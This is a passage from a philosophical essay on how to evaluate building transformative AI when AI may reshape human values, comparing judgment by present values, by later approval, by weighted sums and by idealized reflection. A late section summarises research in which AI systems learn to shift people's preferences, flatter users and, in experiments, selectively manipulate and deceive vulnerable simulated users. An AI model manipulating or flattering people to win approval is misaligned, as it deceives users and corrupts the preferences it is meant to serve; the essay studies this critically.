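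The scores so far reflect how much people now like each way of life. But people also have views about how values should change, and some would accept a future they would not choose for themselves. For example, a father may hope his daughter becomes a doctor and still be glad she was free to become a dancer.

Some wishes apply only as long as the person still has them. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, which usually means wanting to swim if one still feels like it then. Other wishes lack this condition, as when someone who has spent fifty years trying to save Venice wants it to survive even if she stops caring about it. Many people's attachment to skilled work may be of the first kind, so that they want their descendants to have it only if the descendants want it too. Their opposition to slavery is of the second kind, because they would still oppose it if they learned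 that the slaves of 2100 would be content.

People who value tolerance or their descendants' freedom may therefore care less about which values later people have than about how those people acquire them. Suppose people today are considering two ways of building AI. In one, later people form their values freely and can still change course. In the other, a few companies shape those values to suit themselves.

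| | People now, on the way of life alone | People now, including their views about change | People who live there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build, values formed freely | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Build, values shaped by companies | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Do not build | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The scores are again made up. If people today could be certain of the first version, they should build AI, because building scores 7 and not building scores 6. If they think the first version has probability *f*, the expected score for building is 7f + 1(1 − f), or 1 + 6f, which is above 6 only if *f* is more than about 83%. The answer now depends mainly on whether AI would leave people free, which researchers and governments can investigate and influence.

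In one sense the standard still holds, because people are still choosing by their present values, and by those values they can distinguish between two futures whose inhabitants are equally pleased with them. But this also weakens an earlier argument. Even if people can act only from their own present values, it doesn't follow that they should want later people to share those values, since one of them may be respect for other people's choices. "Do not build" therefore follows from the scores people give, not from the standard itself.

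Someone who believes that skilled work is essential to a good life, for her descendants as much as for herself, cannot treat their giving it up as a change in taste. She might respect their freedom to do so, as a religious parent may respect a child's freedom to leave the faith, but she would still think they had lost something. People who value freedom also have to decide whether they would accept descendants who freely chose to abolish it.

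People can also be so open to change that the standard gives no guidance of its own. If people today would accept any values that later people were content with, they could no longer object to companies that made people content by design. They would still be acting on a present value, but that value would be only to defer to whatever later people approved of.

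## Judging by the approval of those who come after

Deferring to later people's approval is also a standard, by which a choice is vindicated if the people who live with the result are glad of it. In expected-utility terms, the choosers calculate with u_after and leave out u_before.

Later people will bear most of the consequences, and they will know what life with transformative AI is like, which nobody can know beforehand. Many people already judge hard decisions by whether those who live with the results approve. If a woman moves abroad against her family's advice and is delighted with the move ten years later, she will probably feel that she was right, and her family may agree.

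But living abroad may have changed what delights her. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) discuss people who use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. They argue that such changes limit how well people can plan, both alone and together.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

The best-known version of this standard comes from public policy. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which change how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. A cafeteria might list its healthier dishes first, because people tend to pick what they see first. Sunstein (2024) explains that some nudges, such as enrolling households in green energy unless they opt out, are meant to benefit other people, but many are meant to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

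*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) spells this out as a test. A nudge is legitimate if the person nudged would afterwards say she was glad of it, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed, and no errors of reasoning. The test is hypothetical because nobody can create these conditions. She must also be glad that she was *nudged*, since someone who would rather make her own mistakes might be glad of the choice but not of the nudge.

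The test is less neutral than it looks. Suppose an official nudges a worker to raise his pension contributions from £140 a month to £200. Whether he would approve under ideal conditions depends on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's distant future than about one's near future, and experts disagree about that. *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* makes the related argument that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves", a broad one that no longer rules out paternalism and a more substantive one that applies to far fewer cases.

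The most important objection here is that a choice can pass the test by changing the values of the person who later judges it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man would rather stay childless than adopt because he values his friendships, volunteering and spare money. The government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is now very glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the government pushed him towards something he did not want, knowing that adopting would change what he wanted.

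Some theories of autonomy would allow this, since the man endorses his new values even after reflecting on how he got them. Pettigrew considers a version in which the man has not decided how much his later values should count, but would have decided against adopting if he had thought about it. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge is wrong, because a government that is allowed to shape its citizens' aims has too much power over them. He compares the nudge to putting party propaganda in schools. The same objection would apply to an AI company if its products gave people values that made them grateful for those products.

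In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They suggest that comparing people's welfare might settle it, although it may be impossible to measure two very different lives on one scale. For hard cases, Sunstein also suggests finding out what well-informed people usually choose. This could help with pensions, but nobody has chosen transformative AI knowing what it is like to live with it.

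### Why gladness can mislead

Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) examines the thinking behind this standard. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realized she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old girl can reason the same way about having a baby, and most people think she should wait. If she has the baby now, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited, even though waiting would have made her a better-educated and better-prepared mother.

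Sometimes this reasoning fails because the later gladness is a mistake. A drug might make someone ruin her life and feel delighted about it, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that she had made a great discovery. But the young mother may not be mistaken about anything. She may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still prefer the world with her child in it. Harman thinks this preference is reasonable.

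She traces the problem to a hidden premise, which she calls *Reflection for Desires*. With this premise included, the argument runs:

1. The chooser predicts that she will be glad of her choice, and that her gladness will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
2. If a person reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will be in no worse a position to judge it, she should prefer it now.
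3. She should therefore prefer the choice now.
4. She should therefore make it.

The second premise sounds plausible because a similar principle may hold for beliefs. If a woman knows that tomorrow she will reasonably believe that it will rain on Saturday, on evidence at least as good as today's, she should arguably believe it already. Beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about Saturday will be the same tomorrow. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which can change. The fourteen-year-old does not yet love the child she might have, so the preference she could reasonably hold later is not yet reasonable.

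Harman's other main case is more controversial. Parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby can expect to love the deaf adult he becomes, and so to be glad they declined. Harman believes they should choose the implant, because she thinks the disadvantages of deafness outweigh the benefits of deaf culture. Many deaf people would disagree. But the case counts against the second premise as long as the parents are not obliged to decline, and the example of the fourteen-year-old does not depend on any view about deafness.

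Pettigrew adapts the argument to the case of Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she does not wait, she will come to love the child she has and would not exchange him for the healthy one she could have had, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

People who live with transformative AI may be in a position similar to Deborah's after the birth. They will love their children and friends, most of whom would not have existed if humanity had chosen differently. Suppose that waiting ten years would have prevented a terrible war over AI. The survivors' great-grandchildren could know this and still reasonably be glad that nobody waited. Their gladness would not show that their ancestors had been right to hurry.

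Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. In her own case, she would be glad she had worked *because* working was the better choice. She thinks later gladness is normally a good reason to believe a choice is right, but other facts can defeat it. The gladness may be unreasonable or result from misleading evidence. It may also come from love for particular people, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

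All of these could apply to people who grow up with transformative AI. For example, they might get most of their information about earlier times from AI systems, and someone who has never needed a job might be unable to imagine being a person whose life revolved around one.

### Glad either way

Both outcomes in the example of the three groups are self-ratifying, so both pass the test. Anyone who judges what humanity should do by what later people will be glad of would have to conclude both that humanity should build AI and that it should not.

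A defender could make the weaker claim that later approval only shows a choice to be reasonable. Any choice humanity made would then be reasonable, because those who came after would approve of it. Harman rejects the weaker claim too. The fourteen-year-old would be glad whether she had a baby now or waited and had a different child in her twenties, but this does not make it reasonable for her to have a baby now.

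Another response is to choose whichever option people would be *more* glad of. In the example, this favours building, because people with AI prefer their own world by seven points (9 to 2) and people without it prefer theirs by five (7 to 2). Harman's counterexample is a mother of four who is only just managing. A fifth child would leave the family considerably worse off. If she had one, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, but if she did not, she would be only mildly pleased with her good sense. She should not have the child, even though she would be much gladder of that choice. Similarly, people with AI companions might be more attached to their world without having better lives.

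Decision theorists have studied a similar problem. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an option *ratifiable* if someone who had settled on it would still think it at least as good as the alternatives. For example, a player might have to choose between a red box and a blue box, set up by someone who is extremely good at predicting which one he will open. If she expects him to open the red box, she puts $1,000 in it and leaves the blue one empty. If she expects him to open the blue box, she puts $10 in it and leaves the red one empty. Once he has decided on red, he can be confident that the money is there, so he has no reason to switch. The same is true if he has decided on blue. Both options are ratifiable, although red is clearly better, so ratifiability isn't enough to identify the best option, even though it can rule some options out.

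Humanity's problem is harder than the player's. His decision changes what he expects to find, but he wants money throughout, so he can compare $1,000 with $10. Deciding to build AI might change what people want, and people in a future with AI and people in a future without it might not agree on any measure for comparing the two.

Even if we cannot choose between options by asking whether people would later approve of them, we might still rule some out because people would regret them. Harman discusses a principle from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that is close to ratifiability. It holds, roughly, that people should not do anything they will wish they had not done. Her examples do not refute it, because the people in them have no such regrets. Applied to AI, the principle would rule out a future whose inhabitants wished that nobody had built AI.

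But Pettigrew has an example in which regret seems acceptable. A different man is thinking of adopting, and the table shows how much he would value each life.

| | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Before he decides | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Becoming a parent would make the man value everything much less, but he would still prefer having the child. Before adopting, he favours it; afterwards he would be glad of it, and he would regret not adopting, so approval supports adopting. Yet he would give up a life he values at 120 for one he values at 12. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret, and that a sound test would have to weigh the man's earlier and later values together.

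Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose AI made people so hard to please that they found little value in their lives, but they thought they would find even less without it. They would truthfully tell a pollster that they were glad humanity had built it. Their answer wouldn't prove that building AI had been a success, because AI would also have caused them to find so little value in their lives.

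### When approval is evidence

Approval could be a sign that a choice was good without being what made it good. How strong a sign it is depends on how likely people would have been to approve of a bad outcome. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes this precise:

P(good | approval) / P(bad | approval) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(approval | good) / P(approval | bad)]

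Suppose an observer initially thinks the outcome is equally likely to be good or bad. If later people would approve of 90% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones, their approval raises the probability that the outcome is good from 50% to 75%. If AI makes people so contented that they would approve of 99% of good outcomes and 90% of bad ones, their approval raises it only to about 52%. If they would approve of every outcome, the probability stays at 50%.

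Disapproval can be much more informative than approval. If the same contented people disapproved of the outcome, the probability that it was good would fall from 50% to about 9%, because they would hardly ever disapprove of a good one. A civilization that had built transformative AI should therefore pay more attention to its citizens' disapproval than to their approval.

The calculation assumes that an outcome can be good or bad regardless of whether people approve of it. Someone who defines a good outcome as one people approve of cannot also use their approval as evidence that the outcome is good.

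Holden Karnofsky's way of judging his own ethical choices helps to show when later approval is worth something. He asks what a future version of himself would think of them after doing things he expects to lead to moral progress, such as learning and reflecting more. He does not simply ask what he will think, because his actual later self might have spent the years absorbing propaganda or making excuses.

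For one person, these two selves are often fairly close, since people usually learn something as they get older. There is less reason to expect this of a society over a century. An idea can spread through a large population because it is true, pleasant to believe, or convenient for the people who run the schools.

Consider two women in 2100 who are both glad that humanity built AI. One has read frank accounts of life before it, has lived for a year in a community that does without it, and has heard the best arguments of people who regret it. The other has an AI companion that has told her since childhood how miserable her great-grandparents were. Both women are later selves in Karnofsky's sense, but only the first is clearly better informed than people today, so her approval is much better evidence. (Even she might have an adaptive preference, if she has merely learned to like what she cannot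 change.)

Nobody will have either woman's testimony when making the decision. People today can only predict what later people will think, and the reasons behind a prediction matter more than the prediction. If they expect approval because AI will cure diseases, the cures are already a reason to build it. Expecting approval because people approve of whatever they grow up with doesn't help them decide whether to build it.

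### Expecting another moral revolution

People who expect values to change again have to decide what this means for them now. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, Danaher and Hopster (2022) identify and classify eight possible responses without defending any of them. They examine how each response depends on how certain people are about the future and on their ethical and metaethical assumptions. (Metaethics is the study of what morality is, including whether there are moral truths.) They also ask whether each response is mainly about what to do or what to believe.

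Certainty matters because people, like Parfit's person who expects to grow wiser, can adopt a better view in advance only if they know what that view will be. Most predictions about values after transformative AI are too vague to make this possible.

Metaethics affects whether later views should count as evidence, as an authority, or as neither. Someone who thinks that people gradually discover moral truths can treat later views as evidence, at least if the conditions for discovery have been good. Someone who thinks that each society creates its own morality has no reason to regard later people as better informed. She might still give their views authority because they have to live with the result, or she might treat them as one more set of opinions and keep her own.

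### Abolition and moral progress

Discounting later approval is open to an objection. People today approve of the abolition of slavery, and most of them grew up in societies that had already abolished it. If approval counts for little when the outcome helped produce it, their approval of abolition, and of everything else they regard as moral progress, might seem to count for little too.

The history of morality might even be a reason to trust later people more. Evan G. Williams, in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that hundreds of generations have believed they had the right values. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress without realizing how much further they had to go. Williams thinks people today are in the same position. If he is right,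 people in 2100 may well notice wrongs that hardly anyone sees now.

History would look like moral progress to people today even if values had changed at random. A reader commenting on *Future-proof ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people see progress because morals have moved closer to their own, and that people in the past would have seen the same changes as a decline.

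As a simple model, suppose that a coin toss moves a society's position on some moral question one step up or down a scale each generation. After *n* generations, its typical distance from where it started is √n steps. People looking back would find that their ancestors sixteen generations ago were typically about four steps away from them, those four generations ago about two steps, and their parents one. History would seem to have been heading towards their own view. But their descendants would move away from that view at the same rate, and they would regard this as decline.

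The model shows that a trend towards present values does not prove that later generations judge better, although real moral change is not a series of coin tosses. Williams needs a further reason to think that the changes were improvements.

In the case of slavery there are very good reasons that do not depend on the approval of people born after abolition. Slaves ran away and rebelled. Frederick Douglass, who escaped in 1838, told audiences in the American North and in Britain what slavery had been like. So people who lived under slavery condemned it, whereas in the example of the three groups, the people in each world prefer their own. Slavery's defenders also relied on false claims about black people's abilities, and many of them profited from slavery.

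Harman's distinction between being glad of something and judging it right also helps here. Many people alive today would not exist if the slave trade had not brought their ancestors together. They can be glad that they and their families exist, and they still condemn the trade. Their judgement is especially credible because it goes against the attachments that might have led them to excuse it.

Other changes are harder to defend in this way. Many people in 1900 would have been appalled by how little their descendants care about chastity, and many of those descendants would find life under the old rules unbearable. Some of the change can be defended with reasons that women gave at the time, such as the unfairness of punishing them for what men did freely. But present approval is weak evidence that the rest was an improvement, and people who discount the approval of later generations should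 also discount some of their own.

The arguments for building transformative AI differ in the same way. A man dying of a disease that AI might cure has a complaint about the world as it is now, and people can assess it by values they already hold. Enthusiasts rely on later approval alone when they promise forms of company and leisure that people will love only once they have changed.

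## Weighing present and later values together

Judging only by present values may ignore people who will spend their whole lives with transformative AI. Because judging only by later approval may ignore everyone alive today, an obvious compromise is to count both groups.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, works out a compromise of this kind for individuals. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he knew that becoming a parent might change his values. He proposes that someone facing such a choice think of herself as an organization whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides on behalf of them all.

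### The weighted sum

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would give her little freedom, so she now scores it 3 and conservation 5. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects that after some years in the police she would score police work 10. As a conservation officer, she would still score conservation 5. Suppose she ignores her past and gives her present self weight *w* and her later self weight 1 − *w*. Police work is then worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

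If she is unsure how things will turn out, she also multiplies by probabilities:

V(a) = Σ p(o|a) · [w · u_now(o) + (1 − w) · u_later(o)]

Here u_later(o) is the score that the self who would live in outcome *o* gives it. The probabilities come from her present self alone. Pettigrew thinks this is fair because all her selves want true beliefs, and her present estimate is her best attempt at having them. But her selves do not all want the same kind of life, so a later self could complain if she counted only her present values.

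The same method can be applied to the three groups, with weight *w* on people now:

V(build) = 3w + 9(1 − w)

V(not build) = 6w + 7(1 − w)

Building wins if *w* is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both options are worth 6.6.

This method excludes two of the six scores in the original table. People with AI would score a world without it 2, and people without AI would score a world with it 2, but these scores don't count because neither group lives in the world it dislikes. The philosopher Krister Bykvist defended a similar restriction in 2006. He imagined someone who would wish he were single if he married and wish he were married if he stayed single, and argued that how a person would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. The restriction avoids the problem of self-ratifying outcomes. Both later groups prefer their own world, but the method compares how good each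 world is for its own inhabitants, which is 9 with AI and 7 without.

Pettigrew combines the scores for each outcome before working out which option is best, and doing it in this order can change the answer. Maura and Noni are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which is either about the president or about politics in the city. Maura would score the first kind of film 3 and the second −5, while Noni would score them the other way round. Each is 75% sure that it is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying at home, and both want to go. But whichever film it is, one of them will score it 3 and the other −5, for an average of −1, which is lower than the 0 for staying at home.

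People could agree to build AI in the same way. Half might be confident that it would let everyone devote themselves to family and religion, and the other half that it would free everyone from both. They would all vote to build it, but about half would be horrified by the result.

The example also shows a weakness in the method, a point Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Matthias Hild. If Maura and Noni describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each scores it 1, the average is 1, and they should go, but if they distinguish the two films, they should stay at home. Pettigrew admits that his own proposal can give different answers at different levels of detail, though he thinks he can deal with this. The scores for "build" are based on the least detailed description possible, so they could easily hide a conflict like Maura and Noni's.

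### Putting everyone on one scale

Suppose researchers decide that people who grow up with AI use the scale too generously, and multiply all their scores by 0.7. These people then score building 6.3 and not building 1.4, so they still strongly prefer their own world. But building is now worse for every value of *w*. Present people score building 3 and not building 6, while later people score building 6.3 if they grow up with AI and not building 7 if they grow up without it. Any multiplier below 7/9, or about 0.78, has this effect.

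For a single chooser with fixed values, multiplying all her utilities by 0.7 is harmless because it leaves her options in the same order. But such a change can cause problems when utilities from different people are combined. Pettigrew compares this to calculating the Earth's average temperature with Celsius readings from the northern hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings from the southern.

The usual way to measure utility does not solve the problem. A researcher might assign 0 to a person's worst outcome and 10 to their best. If the person is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the third outcome's utility is 6. Because the 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, the method shows how one person's outcomes compare with each other, but not how that person's 6 compares with someone else's.

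Like a thermometer's scale, a scale of values has a unit and a zero, and both matter here. When a fixed group of people is choosing, the zero makes no difference, because adding 3 to all of one member's scores raises every option equally. But the later people in the example are different in each option. Adding 3 to the scores of people with AI raises building from 9 to 12 and leaves not building unchanged, so building wins whenever *w* is below 0.625 instead of 0.4. If 3 is subtracted instead, building never wins. Pettigrew shows that the zero matters in this way whenever a choice affects whose values count or what those people value.

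The economist John Harsanyi wrote about this difficulty in the 1950s, in *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes*, and the philosopher R. A. Briggs raised it in 2015 for the different selves of one person. In Harsanyi's best-known solution, one person compares lives by imagining living them. Aneri might ask whether she would rather be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another. If she ranks Ben's outcomes as Ben does and Camille's as Camille does, her answers put both friends on one scale. But she has to imagine their lives accurately, and Paul denies that people can do this for a self they have not yet become. People today would have to imagine being someone who had grown up with transformative AI.

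Another proposal is to score everybody's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If building and not building were the only outcomes anyone considered, people now would score building 0 and not building 1, and each later group would score its own world 1. With weight w on people now, building would be worth 1 − w and not building would be worth 1. Not building would win unless people now had no weight at all, even if they only slightly preferred it. Pettigrew objects that the rule also lets people change their scores just by imagining new outcomes. If a man keeps imagining worse tortures, each one becomes his new 0 and raises his score for lemon ice cream, even though he likes it no more than before.

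A third idea is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves and use them as anchors, much as the freezing and boiling points of water anchor a thermometer. Jacob Ross suggested something similar for comparing moral theories. For example, joining the police will presumably not change how much Aneri likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But Pettigrew points out that her score for "eating chocolate ice cream" is an average over the whole lives in which she eats it, and she scores those lives differently after joining. Only the difference between her scores for chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero.

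His own solution, *matching intervals*, needs only comparisons of differences. Suppose that before joining the police, Aneri scored life as an officer 3 if she ate vanilla ice cream and 4 if she ate chocolate. Looking back, she judges that her liking for the chocolate version has grown by as much as the gap between those two scores, so her new score for it is 5. A second such judgement, about a different outcome, fixes both the unit and the zero of her new scale.

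This seems possible for someone who remembers her old values fairly well. Nobody in 2150 will remember life before transformative AI, but generations overlap. A woman born in 1995 could compare her values at thirty with her values at seventy, and her granddaughter could do the same forty years later. People in a world without AI could build a similar chain, and both chains would start from people alive now, who would supply the common scale. Small errors would add up along each chain, though, and in the example an error of just over 20% is enough to reverse the answer. A more basic problem is that people could make these judgements only after the choice, so before it they would have to guess them.

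According to Villiger's survey, Yoaav Isaacs argues that agents in standard decision theory use only their current preferences, so a change in values poses no problem for the theory. His view removes the need to weigh present and later values together, but it means judging by present values again, with the drawbacks already described.

### Who gets how much weight

Even with a perfect scale, somebody would have to choose *w*. Counting everyone equally seems the fairest way. If 8 billion people are alive now and 80 billion live later, *w* is 8/88, or about 0.09. Building then scores about 8.5 and not building about 6.9, and present values barely affect the result. Even if everybody alive today thought building AI would be the worst thing imaginable, and scored it 0 against 10 for not building, building would still score higher, by about 8.2 to 7.3.

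If each person counts equally, building wins once there are more than 12 billion later people, far fewer than 80 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take a little over ninety years. If the two groups count equally instead, *w* is 0.5 and not building wins by 6.5 to 6. The result depends on whether we count people or groups equally, and the formula doesn't determine which we should do.

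Pettigrew does not think rationality requires any particular weights for a person's selves. He does suggest giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one, because they share its memories and beliefs, share its values, or made sacrifices that benefit it.

Shared values matter because giving past, present and later values equal weight can justify terrible choices. Someone in an oppressive society can work to improve it or learn to approve of it. Suppose she scores the society 2 as it is and 4 with the improvements she could bring about, but would score it 9 unimproved if she learned to approve of it. With equal weights for her past, present and later selves, improving the society is worth 4 and learning to approve of it is worth (2 + 2 + 9)/3, or about 4.3, so she should learn to approve of the oppression. The same reasoning could justify a company in creating any world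 through its products, as long as it could also make people adore that world.

Pettigrew replies that a person can give less weight to a self whose values are far from her own. He illustrates this with Fernando, who is deciding whether to commit a tenth of his pension to charity and knows that in retirement he will want to keep the money for his children. If the weight of his retired self were reduced only by distance in time, a strong enough wish to keep the money would always win. But if distance in values reduces it too, a more extreme wish also gets less weight. In the same way, if a company had made people ecstatic, they would count for less the further their values had moved from anything people value today.

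But the distance between later values and present ones does not show whether the change was for the worse. In a slave-owning society, the values of descendants who rejected slavery would be given less weight just as surely as those of descendants who had learned to love oppression. People would still need to know which changes were legitimate, and that knowledge, not the distance, would then justify the weights.

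Most people alive today will be dead long before 2100, so it may seem odd to give their scores any weight in judging a world they will never see. The idea about sacrifice bears on this worry. Pettigrew discusses Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up many of her own interests to educate her. Roshni is leaning slightly against university, but decides to go because her grandmother would have wanted it. Pettigrew thinks this is a perfectly good reason, and that people can benefit the dead by bringing about what they consistently valued. If he is right, the wishes of people alive today still matter to some extent after they die. It is harder to say how much, particularly if later people owe them more gratitude for some things than for others.

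### Later selves as third parties

Paul objects that the method makes a person treat her future selves as third parties. A woman deciding whether to become a mother would be balancing the claims of several people, like a trustee, when she wants to know whether to live that life herself. As Villiger explains, Paul thinks people should make such decisions from the first-person perspective, by imagining each future as their own. Pettigrew has some sympathy with this objection, and he refuses to require equal weights partly because they could alienate a person from her own decisions.

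One answer is that a distant future self is somewhat like another person. Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that identity over time consists of psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. A weakly connected later self may therefore count as distinct, as in the story of the young Russian. Paul could accept this about extreme cases and still insist that the woman will be the mother.

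In humanity's case, most of the later people are third parties, because new generations will have replaced the people who made the choice. The objection to treating them as third parties therefore has some force only for people young enough to live through the whole change.

However, these weights are harder to defend when the later values belong to other people. A woman who cares less about a future self with alien values is only being partial within her own life, but a government that counted some people for less because their values were unfamiliar would be treating them unjustly. Yet counting everyone equally would mean counting manufactured contentment in full, and the company would get its way.

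Sacrificing one group for another also becomes harder to justify. In the example, building transformative AI leaves each person alive now three points worse off, while the people who live later are two points better off than those who would have lived otherwise. The people who lose get nothing in return and, because of the non-identity problem, it isn't clear that anyone gains.

### Training AI on values it can change

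AI developers face a smaller version of this problem whenever they train a system to satisfy people whose preferences it can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this smaller version.

AI researchers often describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. Researchers train the system to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most total reward. The reward function, which represents what people want, normally stays fixed.

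Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same action may earn a high reward under one reward function and a low reward under another. They call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The choice facing the three groups is ambiguous in this sense.

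In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he hates the idea and scores it −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them has a positive total by the third step, so it learns to convert him. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. We therefore cannot tell from the mathematics whether the system has corrupted Bob or educated him.

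They compare eight objectives that developers might give a system:

| Objective | Values that score each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | It can lock in those values, or leave the person miserable later |
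| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve on those values, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at that step, but they must develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's current values, looking only one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the AI is less capable |
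| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Initial reward corresponds to judging humanity's choice by present values, final reward corresponds to judging it by later ones, and privileged reward could correspond to judging it by idealized values. Real-time reward is closest to a weighted sum, since the people living through each period score that period.

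A system that uses initial reward can still have an incentive to change people's values, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy throughout. Similarly, a generation that used AI to pursue its own ideals could change its descendants into people who suffered from those ideals.

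Real-time reward has a problem similar to the one with counting heads. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two reward functions, that a system that plans far enough ahead will influence people if they would then give higher scores on average in the long run. The initial loss makes no difference, because later gains eventually exceed it. In the example of the three groups, the present generation loses three points from building and each later one gains two. If generations are the same size, building scores higher than not building only if at least two later generations are counted.

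Having a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. It removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but the system can then miss the later harm from quick manipulation. For example, clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the reader's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without deciding which values are right. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved under some of these functions without becoming worse under others. Nobody could complain about the result, but in Bob's case inaction is the only policy that passes.

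Building AI would also fail this test, because people now score building 3 and not building 6. Even if they were persuaded, it would still fail, because people who grew up without AI would score building 2 and not building 7. Their values count because humanity could come to have them. The test also assumes a neutral way of doing nothing. Switching off a chatbot may be neutral, but declining to build AI would shape people's values too. If building were the default, not building would fail the test instead.

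Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to societies, with the reward function representing a population's combined preferences. They also argue that several common training methods resemble the flawed objectives. Training recommender systems to maximize clicks over time resembles optimizing real-time reward, and training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles optimizing final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users. These correspondences are loose, and the examples are toy models that prove only that each objective can fail.

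Later work has demonstrated this danger in experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real people may be harder or easier to manipulate than simulated ones.

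Which objective to use remains an open question. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should stop looking for the right set of preferences to satisfy. An AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. People already hold doctors and teachers, who influence the values of patients and pupils, to such standards without calculating a weighted sum. This approach is promising for a chatbot whose users can take part in the negotiation. But the people with the largest stake in transformative AI cannot take part, and what they would ask for depends on whether humanity builds it.

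## Judging by idealized reflection

People's present values may rest on ignorance or prejudice, and their later values may be a product of AI's influence. To try to avoid both problems, the choosers can instead judge by what people would want if they knew more and had reflected well. They then calculate with a new utility function, u_ideal, which may differ from both u_before and u_after.

In the example of the three groups, people now give building transformative AI a score of 3 and not building it a score of 6. They might raise the first score if they understood how many diseases AI could cure, or lower the second if they realized that they valued skilled work mostly for the status it brought them. By this standard, the choice should be based on the corrected scores, even if nobody alive has ever given those scores.

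### Advice from a better self

Philosophers first worked out the idea for individuals. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

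On this view, we should do what our better selves would advise us to do, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Michael Smith, who defended a similar view in the 1990s, gives the example of a man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash and feels like hitting his opponent. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he is so angry that he would lose control if he got that close, so his better self would advise him to leave. Similarly, a wise and well-coordinated civilization might build transformative AI and be right to do so, yet advise a careless and divided one not to try.

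Smith expected all fully rational people to agree about what anyone should do in given circumstances. Railton's account of a person's good allows different people's better selves to want different things for them. If Smith was wrong, humanity needs some way to reach one answer from what billions of better selves want.

### Extrapolating a whole species

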